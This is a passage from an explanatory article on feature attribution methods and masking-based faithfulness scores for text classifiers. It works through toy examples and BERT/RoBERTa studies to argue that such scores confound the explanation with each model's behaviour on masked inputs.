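# Comparing feature attribution methods across models when masked inputs fall outside the training data

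## What is compared when attribution methods are scored on different models?

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's predictions one at a time. It gives each feature of the input (a word, a pixel, a patch of an image) a score that measures how much that feature contributed to the prediction. If a sentiment classifier labels a film review "positive", the attribution might give "moving" a high score and "the" a score near zero. Terminology varies, and *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) lists relevance, importance, contribution, sensitivity and saliency as synonyms. A doctor may want these scores to see which part of a scan drove a model's diagnosis, and a developer may want them to debug the network.

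The procedure that produces the list is an attribution method. It takes a model f and an input x, so Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, write its output as E(f, x). An attribution therefore depends on the data, the model and the method. Changing any one of them may change the list and any score later given to it. Most of the difficulty in comparing explanations across models comes from this dependence.

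### Two attribution methods

Occlusion, which also goes by the names leave-one-out and single-feature deletion, is the easiest method to describe. Hide one feature, run the model again, and record how far its output falls:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with feature } i \text{ hidden})$$

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace occlusion to Zeiler and Fergus, who slid a patch across an image and recorded the change in the model's output at each position. They also point out that occlusion doesn't test any other combination of present and absent features. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", hiding either word may not change the output because the other still indicates a positive review, and occlusion then gives both a score near zero.

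Integrated gradients starts from calculus. The gradient of the output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when the feature changes slightly, and it can be zero for a feature that plainly matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a tiny example: a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output would have been 0 had x been 0. Their remedy is to choose a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of the features (a black image, say, or a vector of zeros in place of each word's numerical representation), walk in a straight line from the baseline to the input, and add up the gradients on the way:

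$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the walk and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the feature gets a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its class with certain desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that other researchers have since found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims, and offers repaired versions.

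The choice of attribution method matters even when the model is fully known. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the features can be switched on, gives each variable half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two somewhat subjective, which seems right, since no further fact about min would make one answer correct and the other wrong.

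### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model did, and plausible if it convinces a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insisted on keeping the two apart and illustrated why with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use the system make better decisions because highlighted punctuation looks silly and makes them distrust the output, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached that output. If a judge uses a model that predicts reoffending, a convincing explanation that misrepresents the model's reasoning may be worse than no explanation.

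Human opinion therefore cannot measure faithfulness. If people knew how the model worked, they wouldn't need the explanation. When they mark the words they think *ought* to matter, they are grading the model against their own reasoning. Researchers use indirect tests instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes these tests as proxies that rest on differing assumptions and whose conclusions can vary across tasks and models, and it still counts faithfulness as an open validation problem.

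### Scores from masking

The most common proxy treats the attribution as a prediction about the model. If "moving" matters most to the classifier, removing it should reduce the classifier's confidence more than removing any other word. Masking means removing features, either by deleting them or by replacing them with something neutral. The rule that determines the replacement is the removal operator. For text, the replacement is often a special token that stands for an unknown word.

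In an invented example, a classifier is 95% confident that "a truly moving film" is positive. Masking one word at a time lowers the confidence to 0.60 without "moving", 0.85 without "truly", 0.90 without "film" and 0.93 without "a". The occlusion scores are the drops in confidence, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02, and they rank the words in that order. The next step is to mask the words cumulatively, once from the top of the ranking and once from the bottom.

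| Words masked | Confidence in "positive", most important masked first | Confidence in "positive", least important masked first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Two standard scores come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. Let r be the set of top-ranked words. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those words go, and sufficiency is the drop when only those words stay:

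$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

With r = "truly moving", comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.87 = 0.08. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

Both numbers depend on where one cuts the ranking. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, gets around this by averaging over many cuts. Samek and colleagues introduced it for images in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015). With L masking steps, and with x₁..ₖ for the input after the first k features in the ranking have gone,

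$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left[f(x) - f(x_{1..k})\right]$$

and one then takes the mean over all inputs. In the example the drops from the top of the ranking are 0, 0.35, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60. They sum to 2.00, and dividing by five gives an averaged comprehensiveness of 0.40. From the bottom of the ranking the drops are 0, 0.02, 0.08, 0.15 and 0.60, which gives an averaged sufficiency of 0.17. (Keeping only the top words is the same thing as masking the bottom ones, so the two descriptions of sufficiency agree.) Practice varies in the details. DeYoung and colleagues do not mask everything; they cut at the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads.

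In the last row of the table, every word is masked, so the ranking makes no difference, but the drop of 0.60 still adds 0.12 to both averages. That 0.12 is most of the sufficiency score of 0.17, and it depends only on what this classifier outputs for a sentence with no words. The removal operator also affects the scores, though the usual notation leaves it out. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) includes it in the formula as an average over the distribution that supplies the replacement values.

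Fidelity, finally, ignores confidence and looks only at the predicted class. Mask tokens from the top of the ranking until the class changes, and note the share of tokens that this took. If input i has Nᵢ tokens and its class changes after Cᵢ of them, then over K inputs

$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{C_i}{N_i}$$

The example flips to "negative" once two of its four words are removed, so its fidelity is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. An input whose class never changes scores zero, the worst possible value, however good the attribution was. *Faithful to Whom?* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) uses this definition. Jacovi and Goldberg instead use "fidelity" to mean how accurately a simple stand-in model mimics the original's decisions. Subhash and colleagues complain that this kind of double use occurs throughout the literature.

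All of these scores rely on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently, which Jacovi and Goldberg identify but do not endorse. The assumption fails even for the toy classifier. Masking "moving" alone lowers the output by 0.35 and masking "truly" alone lowers it by 0.10, but masking both lowers it by 0.50 rather than 0.45.

### Three comparisons

People use masking scores to answer three questions, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

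One use of masking scores is to decide which of two attribution methods better describes a given model. The model, the data and the removal operator stay fixed, and only the ranking of words changes. On the film reviews in the ERASER benchmark, DeYoung and colleagues scored several methods on a single classifier. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of the input, reached a comprehensiveness of 0.187. Simple gradients reached 0.142, the network's attention weights 0.129, and a random ranking 0.058. Of the three methods, attention agreed best with the words that human annotators had marked but had the lowest comprehensiveness. Masking scores are most reliable for this kind of comparison, but they can still be unfair to one method. Two rankings mask different words first, so the classifier receives different damaged sentences, and its unusual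 behavior on these inputs may not affect both scores equally.

Another question is whether one model's explanations are more faithful than another's. To answer it, an experimenter applies the same method to both models and compares their average scores. The question is reasonable, and Jacovi and Goldberg proposed grading faithfulness by model and task, since some models may allow good enough explanations where others don't. Crothers and colleagues cite a 2021 case in which Yoo and Qi found lower scores for RoBERTa than for BERT, a widely used text encoder of similar design, and suggested that RoBERTa may be less interpretable. But when the model changes, the attributions and the response to masking both change, and the score depends on both. For example, a second classifier might also be 95% confident about "a truly moving film" and rank the four words identically, but never drop below 0.60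 however many of them are masked. Its fidelity on that sentence would be 0, against 0.5 for the first classifier, even though the explanations are the same.

In ERASER, a random ranking, which carries no information about any model, can score better in one setting than one of the benchmark's strongest methods does in another. On BoolQ, which pairs yes/no questions with long Wikipedia passages, the random ranking's sufficiency was 0.005, close to no drop. On e-SNLI, a set of short sentence pairs, LIME scored 0.389, and lower is better. The classifiers differed as well as the data. The one for BoolQ was weak, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.471 against 0.960 for e-SNLI, and presumably its output barely moved whatever anyone removed. DeYoung and colleagues included random rankings as a point of reference because the metrics depend on the underlying model. A later paper, *Normalized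 AOPC* (2024), goes further and argues that a model's inner workings set the highest and lowest AOPC that any ranking can reach on it.

Sundararajan and colleagues require an attribution method to give identical results for two networks that compute the same function, whatever their internal design. This axiom applies only to networks with equal outputs on *all* inputs, including sentences full of mask tokens. It therefore does not apply to two classifiers that agree on every ordinary review but differ on masked ones.

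The remaining question is whether a ranking of methods carries over from one model to another, for example whether LIME beats gradients on both. Answering it requires much less than comparing models does, because only the order of scores within each model matters, so the scores don't have to share a scale. In the ERASER results, LIME had higher comprehensiveness than simple gradients on six of the seven datasets, even though its own score ranged from 0.006 to 0.437. Each dataset had its own classifier, so the figures cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the data. A method might also get identical scores on two models but be the best available method on only one of them.

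### How researchers came to state the problem

Samek and colleagues recognized when they introduced AOPC that such scores depend on more than the attribution method. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, they also measured the area between two curves, one from removing the least relevant regions of an image first and one from removing the most relevant first. They describe this area as an indicator of three things: how good the heat-map technique is, how good the classifier's scoring function is, and how well the removal process takes away information without introducing spurious structure.

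Sundararajan and colleagues objected that if scrambling the most important pixels lowers a classifier's score, the cause may be that the network never saw anything like the scrambled image in training. They worried less about linear and logistic models, which are simple enough that removing a feature causes no strange interactions. They also considered checking attributions against human-drawn boxes around objects, but noted that a classifier may legitimately use the surroundings, such as the leaf under a butterfly. They concluded that every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish between artefacts of perturbing the data, "a misbehaving model, and a misbehaving attribution method".

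Three people searched for such a test without success, and they qualified their report with "roughly", so it doesn't prove that no such test exists. It did persuade them to give up on measurement and derive their method from axioms instead. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness on any network that is differentiable almost everywhere, so completeness can't be used to show that the explanations of one such network are better than those of another. The method also uses unfamiliar inputs, since most points on the line between a zero vector and the representation of "moving" correspond to no word.

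Six years later, Crothers and colleagues studied the same problem in text classifiers. They found large gaps in fidelity between models of similar accuracy, and concluded that masking scores can be used to compare explanations of one model but should not be used to rank models by interpretability. They left open the problem of "comparing faithfulness without relying on variable model-specific behaviour on out-of-domain samples". An out-of-domain (or out-of-distribution) sample is an input unlike those in the training data. They suggested a rank correlation with the effects of masking each feature individually as a possible approach, and added that it remains hard to "disentangle data, model, and explanation method". The revised version of the paper, *Robust Infidelity* (2023), proposes calling the measured property "sensitivity to iterative masking" rather than faithfulness, and restates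 the challenge as comparing faithfulness without the pitfalls of "initialization-specific behaviour". The new wording is more specific, since even two models with the same architecture and comparable accuracy can get very different scores if their training began from different random weights.

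## Why do equally accurate models get different masking scores?

The suggestion that RoBERTa is less interpretable than BERT began as a side result in a paper about something else. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, wanted to make text classifiers harder to fool, so they trained BERT and RoBERTa on extra examples in which an algorithm had swapped words for near-synonyms until the prediction changed. They also wanted to know whether this training made the models easier to explain. For 1,000 test reviews per dataset, they ranked the words with LIME, removed the top ten one after another, and computed AOPC from the drops in confidence. The ordinary versions of the two models, without the extra examples, got these results:

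| Dataset | Accuracy, BERT | Accuracy, RoBERTa | AOPC, BERT | AOPC, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 93.97 | 95.26 | 7.78 | 0.35 |
| MR (single sentences from film reviews) | 85.40 | 87.52 | 33.43 | 0.01 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 96.34 | 97.26 | 12.78 | −1.09 |

RoBERTa was more accurate than BERT on all three datasets, yet its confidence barely changed when the words that LIME ranked highest were removed. On Yelp, its confidence rose slightly. Yoo and Qi concluded that RoBERTa "might be less interpretable than BERT".

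Another of their results makes this hard to accept. They trained a BERT model on MR with extra reviews that they had translated into German and back. Its accuracy was 85.65, almost the same as ordinary BERT's, but its AOPC was 0.39 instead of 33.43. If AOPC measures interpretability, a few thousand paraphrases removed nearly all of BERT's interpretability on short reviews, while the same treatment lowered it by less than two points on IMDB and on Yelp. It seems more likely that the paraphrases changed how the model reacts to missing words, or that something went wrong in that run.

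### Different starting weights, and no training at all

*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021) compared BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each on a wider range of texts. It measured infidelity, the share of tokens masked before the predicted class changes, so lower is better. With KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by masking many combinations of words, BERT's infidelity on IMDB was 10% and RoBERTa's was 19%. The order reversed on financial news headlines, where BERT had 60% and RoBERTa 54%. Integrated gradients showed the same reversal, with 39% for BERT and 47% for RoBERTa on IMDB, and 68% and 62% on the headlines.

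So BERT came out ahead on film reviews and behind on headlines. Yoo and Qi scored explanations only on reviews, where one would expect BERT to look good. Their near-zero scores for RoBERTa also look odd beside the results of Zafar and colleagues. On single sentences from film reviews, that team's RoBERTa classifier changed its prediction after 25% of the tokens were masked in the order KernelSHAP ranked them, and after 67% even when the order was random. The two teams trained their models differently and used different attribution methods, either of which might explain the discrepancy.

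Zafar and colleagues then retrained each classifier from different random weights. This was a mild change, because only the small classification head on top of the pretrained encoder (the part that turns text into vectors) got new starting values. The two versions made the same prediction on 88% to 98% of the test texts, depending on the dataset and encoder, but their attributions agreed much less. For a sentence about a "deftly wrought suspense yarn", both versions of a classifier predicted "positive". The top quarter of the ranking was "substance", "rather", "at", "yarn", "coloring" and "movie" in one version, and "heart", "suspense", "at", "yarn" and two fragments of "deftly" in the other. The lists share two of ten distinct tokens, an overlap of 20%. The average overlap across all 16 combinations of encoder and dataset was higher, at 56% for integrated gradients and 65% for KernelSHAP.

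The two versions may still give different outputs on the unfamiliar inputs that integrated gradients evaluates between the baseline and the actual input. If so, the attributions differ because the versions compute different functions, and the attribution methods need not have failed.

Crothers and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that masking *scores* also vary with initialisation. The inference is reasonable, but it goes beyond the published figures. Zafar and colleagues report infidelity for only one of the two trained versions, so their tables do not show how large the effect on scores would be.

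Zafar and colleagues scored untrained classifiers, keeping each encoder as it was and giving the head random weights. On the headlines, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 85% to 19%, worse than guessing among three classes, but its infidelity under KernelSHAP improved from 54% to 19%. In 10 of the 16 combinations, the untrained classifier had a better KernelSHAP score than the trained one. Attribution methods also usually beat a random ranking on untrained classifiers. For BERT on film-review sentences, KernelSHAP had an infidelity of 26%, compared with 49% for the random ranking.

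An untrained classifier still computes a function that an attribution can describe accurately, so a good score on a useless model is not in itself a mistake. But few people would call the useless model more interpretable. A random head probably gives all classes similar scores, so a small disturbance can change which class wins. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) reports an example from models that plan vehicle routes. Disturbing the most important stop changed the decision of one trained model in 47% of steps and of its randomly initialised counterpart in 27%. The log-probability of the chosen stop fell by 6.18 in the trained model but by only 0.01 in the random one, so the random model's decisions flipped with almost no change in its output.

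A random head can also have the opposite effect. The untrained RoBERTa classifier for IMDB apparently assigned every review to the same class, and its infidelity was 99% or 100% regardless of the ranking.

### Eight classifiers on four datasets

Zafar and colleagues left the causes for later work, and Crothers and colleagues investigated them. They used eight ready-made classifiers from TCAB, a public benchmark of attacks on text classifiers. There was one BERT and one RoBERTa model for each of four datasets: film-review sentences (SST-2), tweets about climate change, and two collections of online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not (Wikipedia Toxic Comments and Civil Comments). Crothers and colleagues ranked tokens with integrated gradients, using 30 steps from a baseline of zeros, and replaced them in that order with the unknown-word token. They used 200 texts per classifier,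 for a total of 1,600.

One of their examples is the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words", from a positive review. The classifier is initially 99.1% confident that the phrase is positive. The table shows its confidence as words are removed in order of importance, first with a placeholder in each gap and then with the gap closed.

| Word removed at this step | Confidence in "positive", word replaced by placeholder | Confidence in "positive", word deleted |
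|---|---|---|
| (none) | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| beautiful | 97.6 | 98.6 |
| images | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| solemn | 71.7 | 88.0 |
| The | 86.0 | 94.2 |
| and | 94.8 | 94.6 |

Confidence falls to 71.7% after the three top-ranked words are masked, then rises again. The final input is five placeholders and the word "words", which the classifier labels as praise with 95% confidence. Because the predicted class never changes, the phrase gets a fidelity of zero. The rise in confidence also lowers AOPC. The average drop over the six rows is 8.2 points with placeholders, but it would have been 14.4 if confidence had stayed at its lowest value.

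Crothers and colleagues consider the ranking correct in this example because confidence was lowest when the three top-ranked words were gone. This evidence is suggestive at best, since they tried only one order and another might have changed the class. Even so, the example shows behavior in a trained classifier that should not count against any explanation of the original phrase.

The table below shows the results for all eight classifiers. The never-flip rate is the share of inputs whose predicted class never changed during masking. Crothers and colleagues report every column except the last, which is calculated from the two before it.

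| Dataset | Model | F1 | Fidelity | Never-flip rate | Tokens masked before a flip, among inputs that flip (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT | 91.0 | 49.1 | 35.0% | 24% |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa | 92.0 | 45.5 | 35.5% | 29% |
| Wikipedia Toxic | BERT | 90.3 | 30.4 | 9.0% | 67% |
| Wikipedia Toxic | RoBERTa | 90.7 | 11.8 | 86.0% | 16% |
| Civil Comments | BERT | 83.6 | 10.3 | 88.0% | 14% |
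| Civil Comments | RoBERTa | 83.0 | 5.0 | 94.0% | 17% |
| Climate tweets | BERT | 65.0 | 67.8 | 5.5% | 28% |
| Climate tweets | RoBERTa | 74.6 | 72.2 | 14.0% | 16% |

On Wikipedia Toxic, the BERT and RoBERTa classifiers are almost equally accurate, but BERT's fidelity score is more than twice RoBERTa's. The usual interpretation is that BERT's explanations are much more faithful.

### Inputs that never flip

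The calculated column gives a different picture. An input that never flips scores zero, so the average comes entirely from the rest. If q is the never-flip rate and s is the mean score of the inputs that do flip, then

$$\text{fidelity} = (1-q)\,s, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\text{fidelity}}{1-q}$$

For RoBERTa on Wikipedia Toxic, s = 0.118 / 0.14 = 0.84, so the inputs that flip do so after about 16% of their tokens are masked, starting with the highest ranked. For BERT, s = 0.304 / 0.91 = 0.33, so the inputs that flip typically do so after about 67% are masked. RoBERTa therefore has the higher s, although BERT has the higher score before the division (0.304 against 0.118).

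Crothers and colleagues interpret RoBERTa's fidelity of 0.118 to mean that, on average, 88.2% of tokens must be removed before the class changes. That average counts every comment whose class never changes as 100%, so it combines a large group at 100% with a small group at around 16%. There may be hardly any comments near 88%.

The calculation assumes that the fidelity and the never-flip rate come from the same sample. The paper does not say this explicitly, but all eight never-flip rates are multiples of half a percent, as they would be with 200 texts per classifier. A more serious limitation is that different comments flip in each model, so the reversal does not show that RoBERTa's explanations are better. If the sample has 200 comments, RoBERTa's 16% is based on 28 of them and BERT's 67% on 182. The gap in the headline score comes from how often the classifiers flip, while the gap in how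 quickly they flip favors RoBERTa. On SST-2, where the never-flip rates are nearly equal, the adjustment leaves BERT slightly ahead.

BERT may flip on 91% of the comments and RoBERTa on only 14% because BERT classifies a long row of placeholders as toxic, while RoBERTa classifies it as inoffensive. About 91% of the comments in the validation set are inoffensive. If the sample has the same mix, it contains roughly 18 toxic comments, so well over a hundred of BERT's 182 flips must have been from inoffensive to toxic. The proposed difference would explain this, since nearly all inoffensive comments would eventually flip in BERT as more words were masked. RoBERTa's flips would come mainly from toxic comments, which might need to lose only an insult or two. This is a guess, because Crothers and colleagues do not break the flips down by class. If it is right, BERT gets a higher fidelity score because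 it oddly classifies text with no content as toxic.

### Masking as an attack

Masking scores differ partly because some predictions shouldn't change when words are removed. Crothers and colleagues point out that removing words one by one from an inoffensive comment is very unlikely to produce a truly toxic one. A classifier that keeps calling the comment inoffensive is behaving correctly, but it gets the worst possible fidelity score.

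They compare masking to an adversarial attack, which changes an input in a way that alters the prediction but not the correct answer. In one example, a BERT classifier correctly labels a report about a recall vote in Venezuela as world news. The label changes to business news when an attack replaces "vote" with "election", and also when "vote" is masked. The change under masking improves the classifier's fidelity score because a single important token changed the class, although anyone studying attacks would consider it a weakness.

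The comparison works less well for film reviews. Without "beautiful", "images" and "solemn", little of the original praise is left and the phrase no longer has an obviously correct label, so still predicting "positive" with 95% confidence is hardly a sign of robustness. Faithfulness concerns the model's reasoning, not correct labels, but the score can also be misleading as a measure of that reasoning. If a classifier predicts "inoffensive" by default and changes that prediction only when it detects evidence of offense, no word in a polite comment is the reason for the prediction, and ranking the words present explains little.

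A later experiment tested a class with no marker of its own. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) fine-tuned 200 RoBERTa classifiers that differed only in their random seeds and kept a subset with equal accuracy. The classifiers first had to separate ten-word sentences containing "John" from otherwise identical ones containing "James", and their explanations agreed almost perfectly across seeds. The researchers then replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. For that class, the average correlation between one classifier's explanation and the mean of the others fell to about 0.7. The researchers did not compute masking scores, and they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. Still, explanations seem to depend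 more on chance when a class has no marker of its own, and the same may apply to "not toxic".

The similarity between masking and adversarial attacks is also relevant to Yoo and Qi's other claim, that adversarial training (adding attacked texts to the training data) makes models more interpretable. In their experiment, it raised BERT's AOPC from 7.78 to 10.74 on IMDB, but by less than a point on MR and Yelp. Crothers and colleagues retrained each of the eight classifiers against each of four kinds of attack, producing 32 new models, and measured fidelity again on unattacked texts.

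| Dataset | BERT, before | BERT, after (range over four attacks) | RoBERTa, before | RoBERTa, after (range over four attacks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 49.1 | 45.4 to 49.9 | 45.5 | 42.0 to 49.2 |
| Wikipedia Toxic | 30.4 | 41.2 to 64.3 | 11.8 | 28.0 to 61.3 |
| Civil Comments | 10.3 | 32.1 to 80.5 | 5.0 | 60.3 to 86.9 |
| Climate tweets | 67.8 | 65.8 to 69.4 | 72.2 | 68.8 to 72.4 |

They conclude that adversarial training has no consistent effect on fidelity across datasets. That is fair, but the pattern on ordinary texts is more consistent than this suggests. Fidelity rose in all 16 models trained on toxic comments, often by a large amount, and changed by less than four points in the other 16. On Civil Comments, RoBERTa had scored half as high as BERT, but it scored higher after training against any of the four attacks. Perhaps training on altered comments changed which class these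 models predict when few words remain. The retrained models' never-flip rates would help test this, but the table gives only fidelity.

Fidelity also rose when Crothers and colleagues measured it on successful attacks against the original classifiers. For BERT on Wikipedia Toxic, it went from 30.4 to between 70 and 79. Attackers try to change as little as possible, so the prediction often depends on a few altered tokens, and masking those restores the original class. In this setting, fidelity is a sensible measure of how few tokens an attack depends on, and using it this way does not require deciding whether the model is interpretable.

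### Does the unfamiliar input cause the gap?

Crothers and colleagues attribute the erratic behaviour to masked texts being unlike anything in the training data. To test whether masked texts are that different, the researchers represented each text as a vector of 768 numbers, taken from the encoder's second-last layer and averaged over tokens, and computed the centre of these vectors for each dataset. They then masked half as many tokens as the average text contains and used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors, to measure how far the representations had moved from the centre.

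| Dataset | Shift, BERT | Shift, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Wikipedia Toxic | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Civil Comments | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Climate tweets | 0.46 | 0.34 |

Masking moved the representations in every case. It also made them more alike, presumably because the same placeholder filled more and more of each text. In two-dimensional maps of the vectors, masking just two tokens moved the SST-2 texts, which average about 12 tokens in the sample, far from the original data. The longer Wikipedia comments, at about 97 tokens, moved much less with each masked token, but they need many more tokens masked before the class changes.

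Crothers and colleagues measured the shift but only inferred its role in the scores, writing that it "may be responsible." The figures fit this inference only loosely. On Wikipedia Toxic, RoBERTa's representations moved less than BERT's, which they suggest may explain why RoBERTa's predictions so rarely changed. But on Civil Comments, BERT's representations moved twice as far as RoBERTa's, and the never-flip rates were still 88% and 94%. SST-2 had the smallest shifts but only a middling never-flip rate of about 35%. The two encoders also have separate internal spaces, so a shift of 0.15 in one is not necessarily smaller in any meaningful sense than a shift of 0.40 in the other.

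A stronger test would change only how a model behaves on masked inputs. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues did almost exactly this in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) to show how easily the scores can be inflated. They trained a detector to tell complete texts from texts with the highlighted words removed and from the highlighted words alone. Complete texts went to the original classifier, so its predictions and explanations on the test set stayed the same. For the other inputs, the system returned whatever confidence would maximise the score.

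On film reviews, adding the masked-input detector raised the comprehensiveness of integrated gradients from 0.26 to 0.83 while the F1 score stayed at 92.4. The score of a random ranking rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME had reached on the unaltered classifier. A model's behaviour on masked inputs alone can therefore change scores by more than the difference between a good ranking and a useless one. BERT and RoBERTa have no such detector, and the experiment doesn't measure how much of the gap between their scores has this cause. Some of the gap could still reflect a real difference in how well integrated gradients describes each model.

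### Advice, and what has happened since

Crothers and colleagues advise against comparing models with any method that assumes they respond alike to partly masked texts. They also recommend checking whether removing words could change the correct answer in the dataset, and asking whether reliance on a few words is desirable, since it may make a model less fair or easier to attack. The first piece of advice has the firmest support, because the never-flip rates already show that the models respond differently, whatever the reason.

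The evidence is limited to two older encoders with small classification heads, BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019). Later studies have confirmed that chance in training affects explanations. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024), Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French relative of RoBERTa, to separate news from opinion articles. Different seeds gave similar accuracy but variable explanations. A simpler model built on linguistic features gave identical explanations every time but was less accurate. Loncour and colleagues extended the work to other tasks, using CamemBERT for French texts and RoBERTa for English ones. Neither study repeats the comparison of fidelity and never-flip rates, so the size of the gap in newer models is still unknown.

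Papers still compare models in the way Crothers and colleagues warned against. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) compares a new architecture with a standard one, finds that masking important features hurts the new one more, and reports that such a pattern "is interpreted as stronger faithfulness". Others have tried to correct for differences between models. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) rescales sufficiency and comprehensiveness by the output for a blank input, then divides each score by that of a random ranking. Dividing by a random ranking cannot remove every gap. In the IMDB results of Zafar and colleagues, BERT and RoBERTa both had 58% infidelity under random masking, but their infidelity under KernelSHAP still differed by a factor of almost two.

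## Can a perfect attribution score worse on one model than on another?

It can, and four features are enough to show it. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, in *Normalized AOPC*, start with two models that are plain weighted sums, so there is no doubt about how much each feature contributes:

$$f_1(x) = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$$
$$f_2(x) = 0.0x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

When all four features equal 1, both models output 1.0. Masking a feature sets it to 0 and lowers the output by its weight, so the weights are the true attributions. The table shows the total drop in output as the features are masked in the true order of importance and in the reverse order.

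| Features masked | f₁, most important first | f₁, least important first | f₂, most important first | f₂, least important first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

The averages are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. (Edin and colleagues average over the four masking steps only. Samek and colleagues also count the unmasked input as a step, which would shrink every score here by the same factor.) Both explanations are correct, but the second model does better on both scores because it puts most of its weight on one feature. That may be good in a model, but Edin and colleagues argue that researchers should measure it separately, with entropy, which captures how evenly the attribution is spread.

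*AttributionLab* (2023) describes the same effect for images whose pixels are either 0 or 1. The best possible curve falls in a straight line as the 1s disappear and then stays at zero, so the area under it depends on how many 1s there are. The best attainable area is about 0.05 if a tenth of the pixels are 1s and about 0.30 if six tenths are.

### Models that combine features

Real classifiers are not weighted sums, and interactions between features make the problem worse. The next two toy models combine features with OR (∨) and AND (∧):

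$$f_3(x) = 0.7(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \lor x_4)$$
$$f_4(x) = 0.7(x_1 \land x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \land x_4)$$

In the OR model, masking x₁ has no effect while x₂ remains. The highest AOPC comes from masking x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ in that order, with drops of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0 and an average of 0.6. The lowest comes from masking one feature of each pair and then the remaining light feature, which gives drops of 0, 0, 0.3 and 1.0 and an average of 0.325. In the AND model, masking one feature removes its pair's entire contribution. Masking x₁ and then x₃ brings the output to zero in two steps, for an average of 0.925, while masking the two light features first gives 0.65.

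The AND model's worst possible ranking has a comprehensiveness of 0.65, which is higher than the OR model's best of 0.6. On sufficiency, where lower is better, the OR model's worst ranking (0.6) beats the AND model's best (0.65). We therefore learn nothing about the explanations by comparing the two models on either score.

The definition of a perfect attribution is also less clear here. Shapley values are a natural candidate, and they are the same for both models, 0.35 for each heavy feature and 0.15 for each light one. Ranking features by these values gives the best comprehensiveness on the OR model, but a sufficiency of 0.40 when 0.325 is attainable. On the AND model, it gives the best sufficiency, but a comprehensiveness of 0.85 when 0.925 is attainable. No single ranking achieves the best score on both metrics for either model.

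Earlier work had already found that Shapley values need not give the best order. *WeightedSHAP* (2022) shows that they can fail to rank the more influential feature first, and do so more often when features are highly correlated. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) gives a condition under which sorting by Shapley value does optimise a masking score, and a counterexample.

### A common scale

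The proposed remedy is to locate each score between the lowest and highest values that any ranking could reach on the same model and input:

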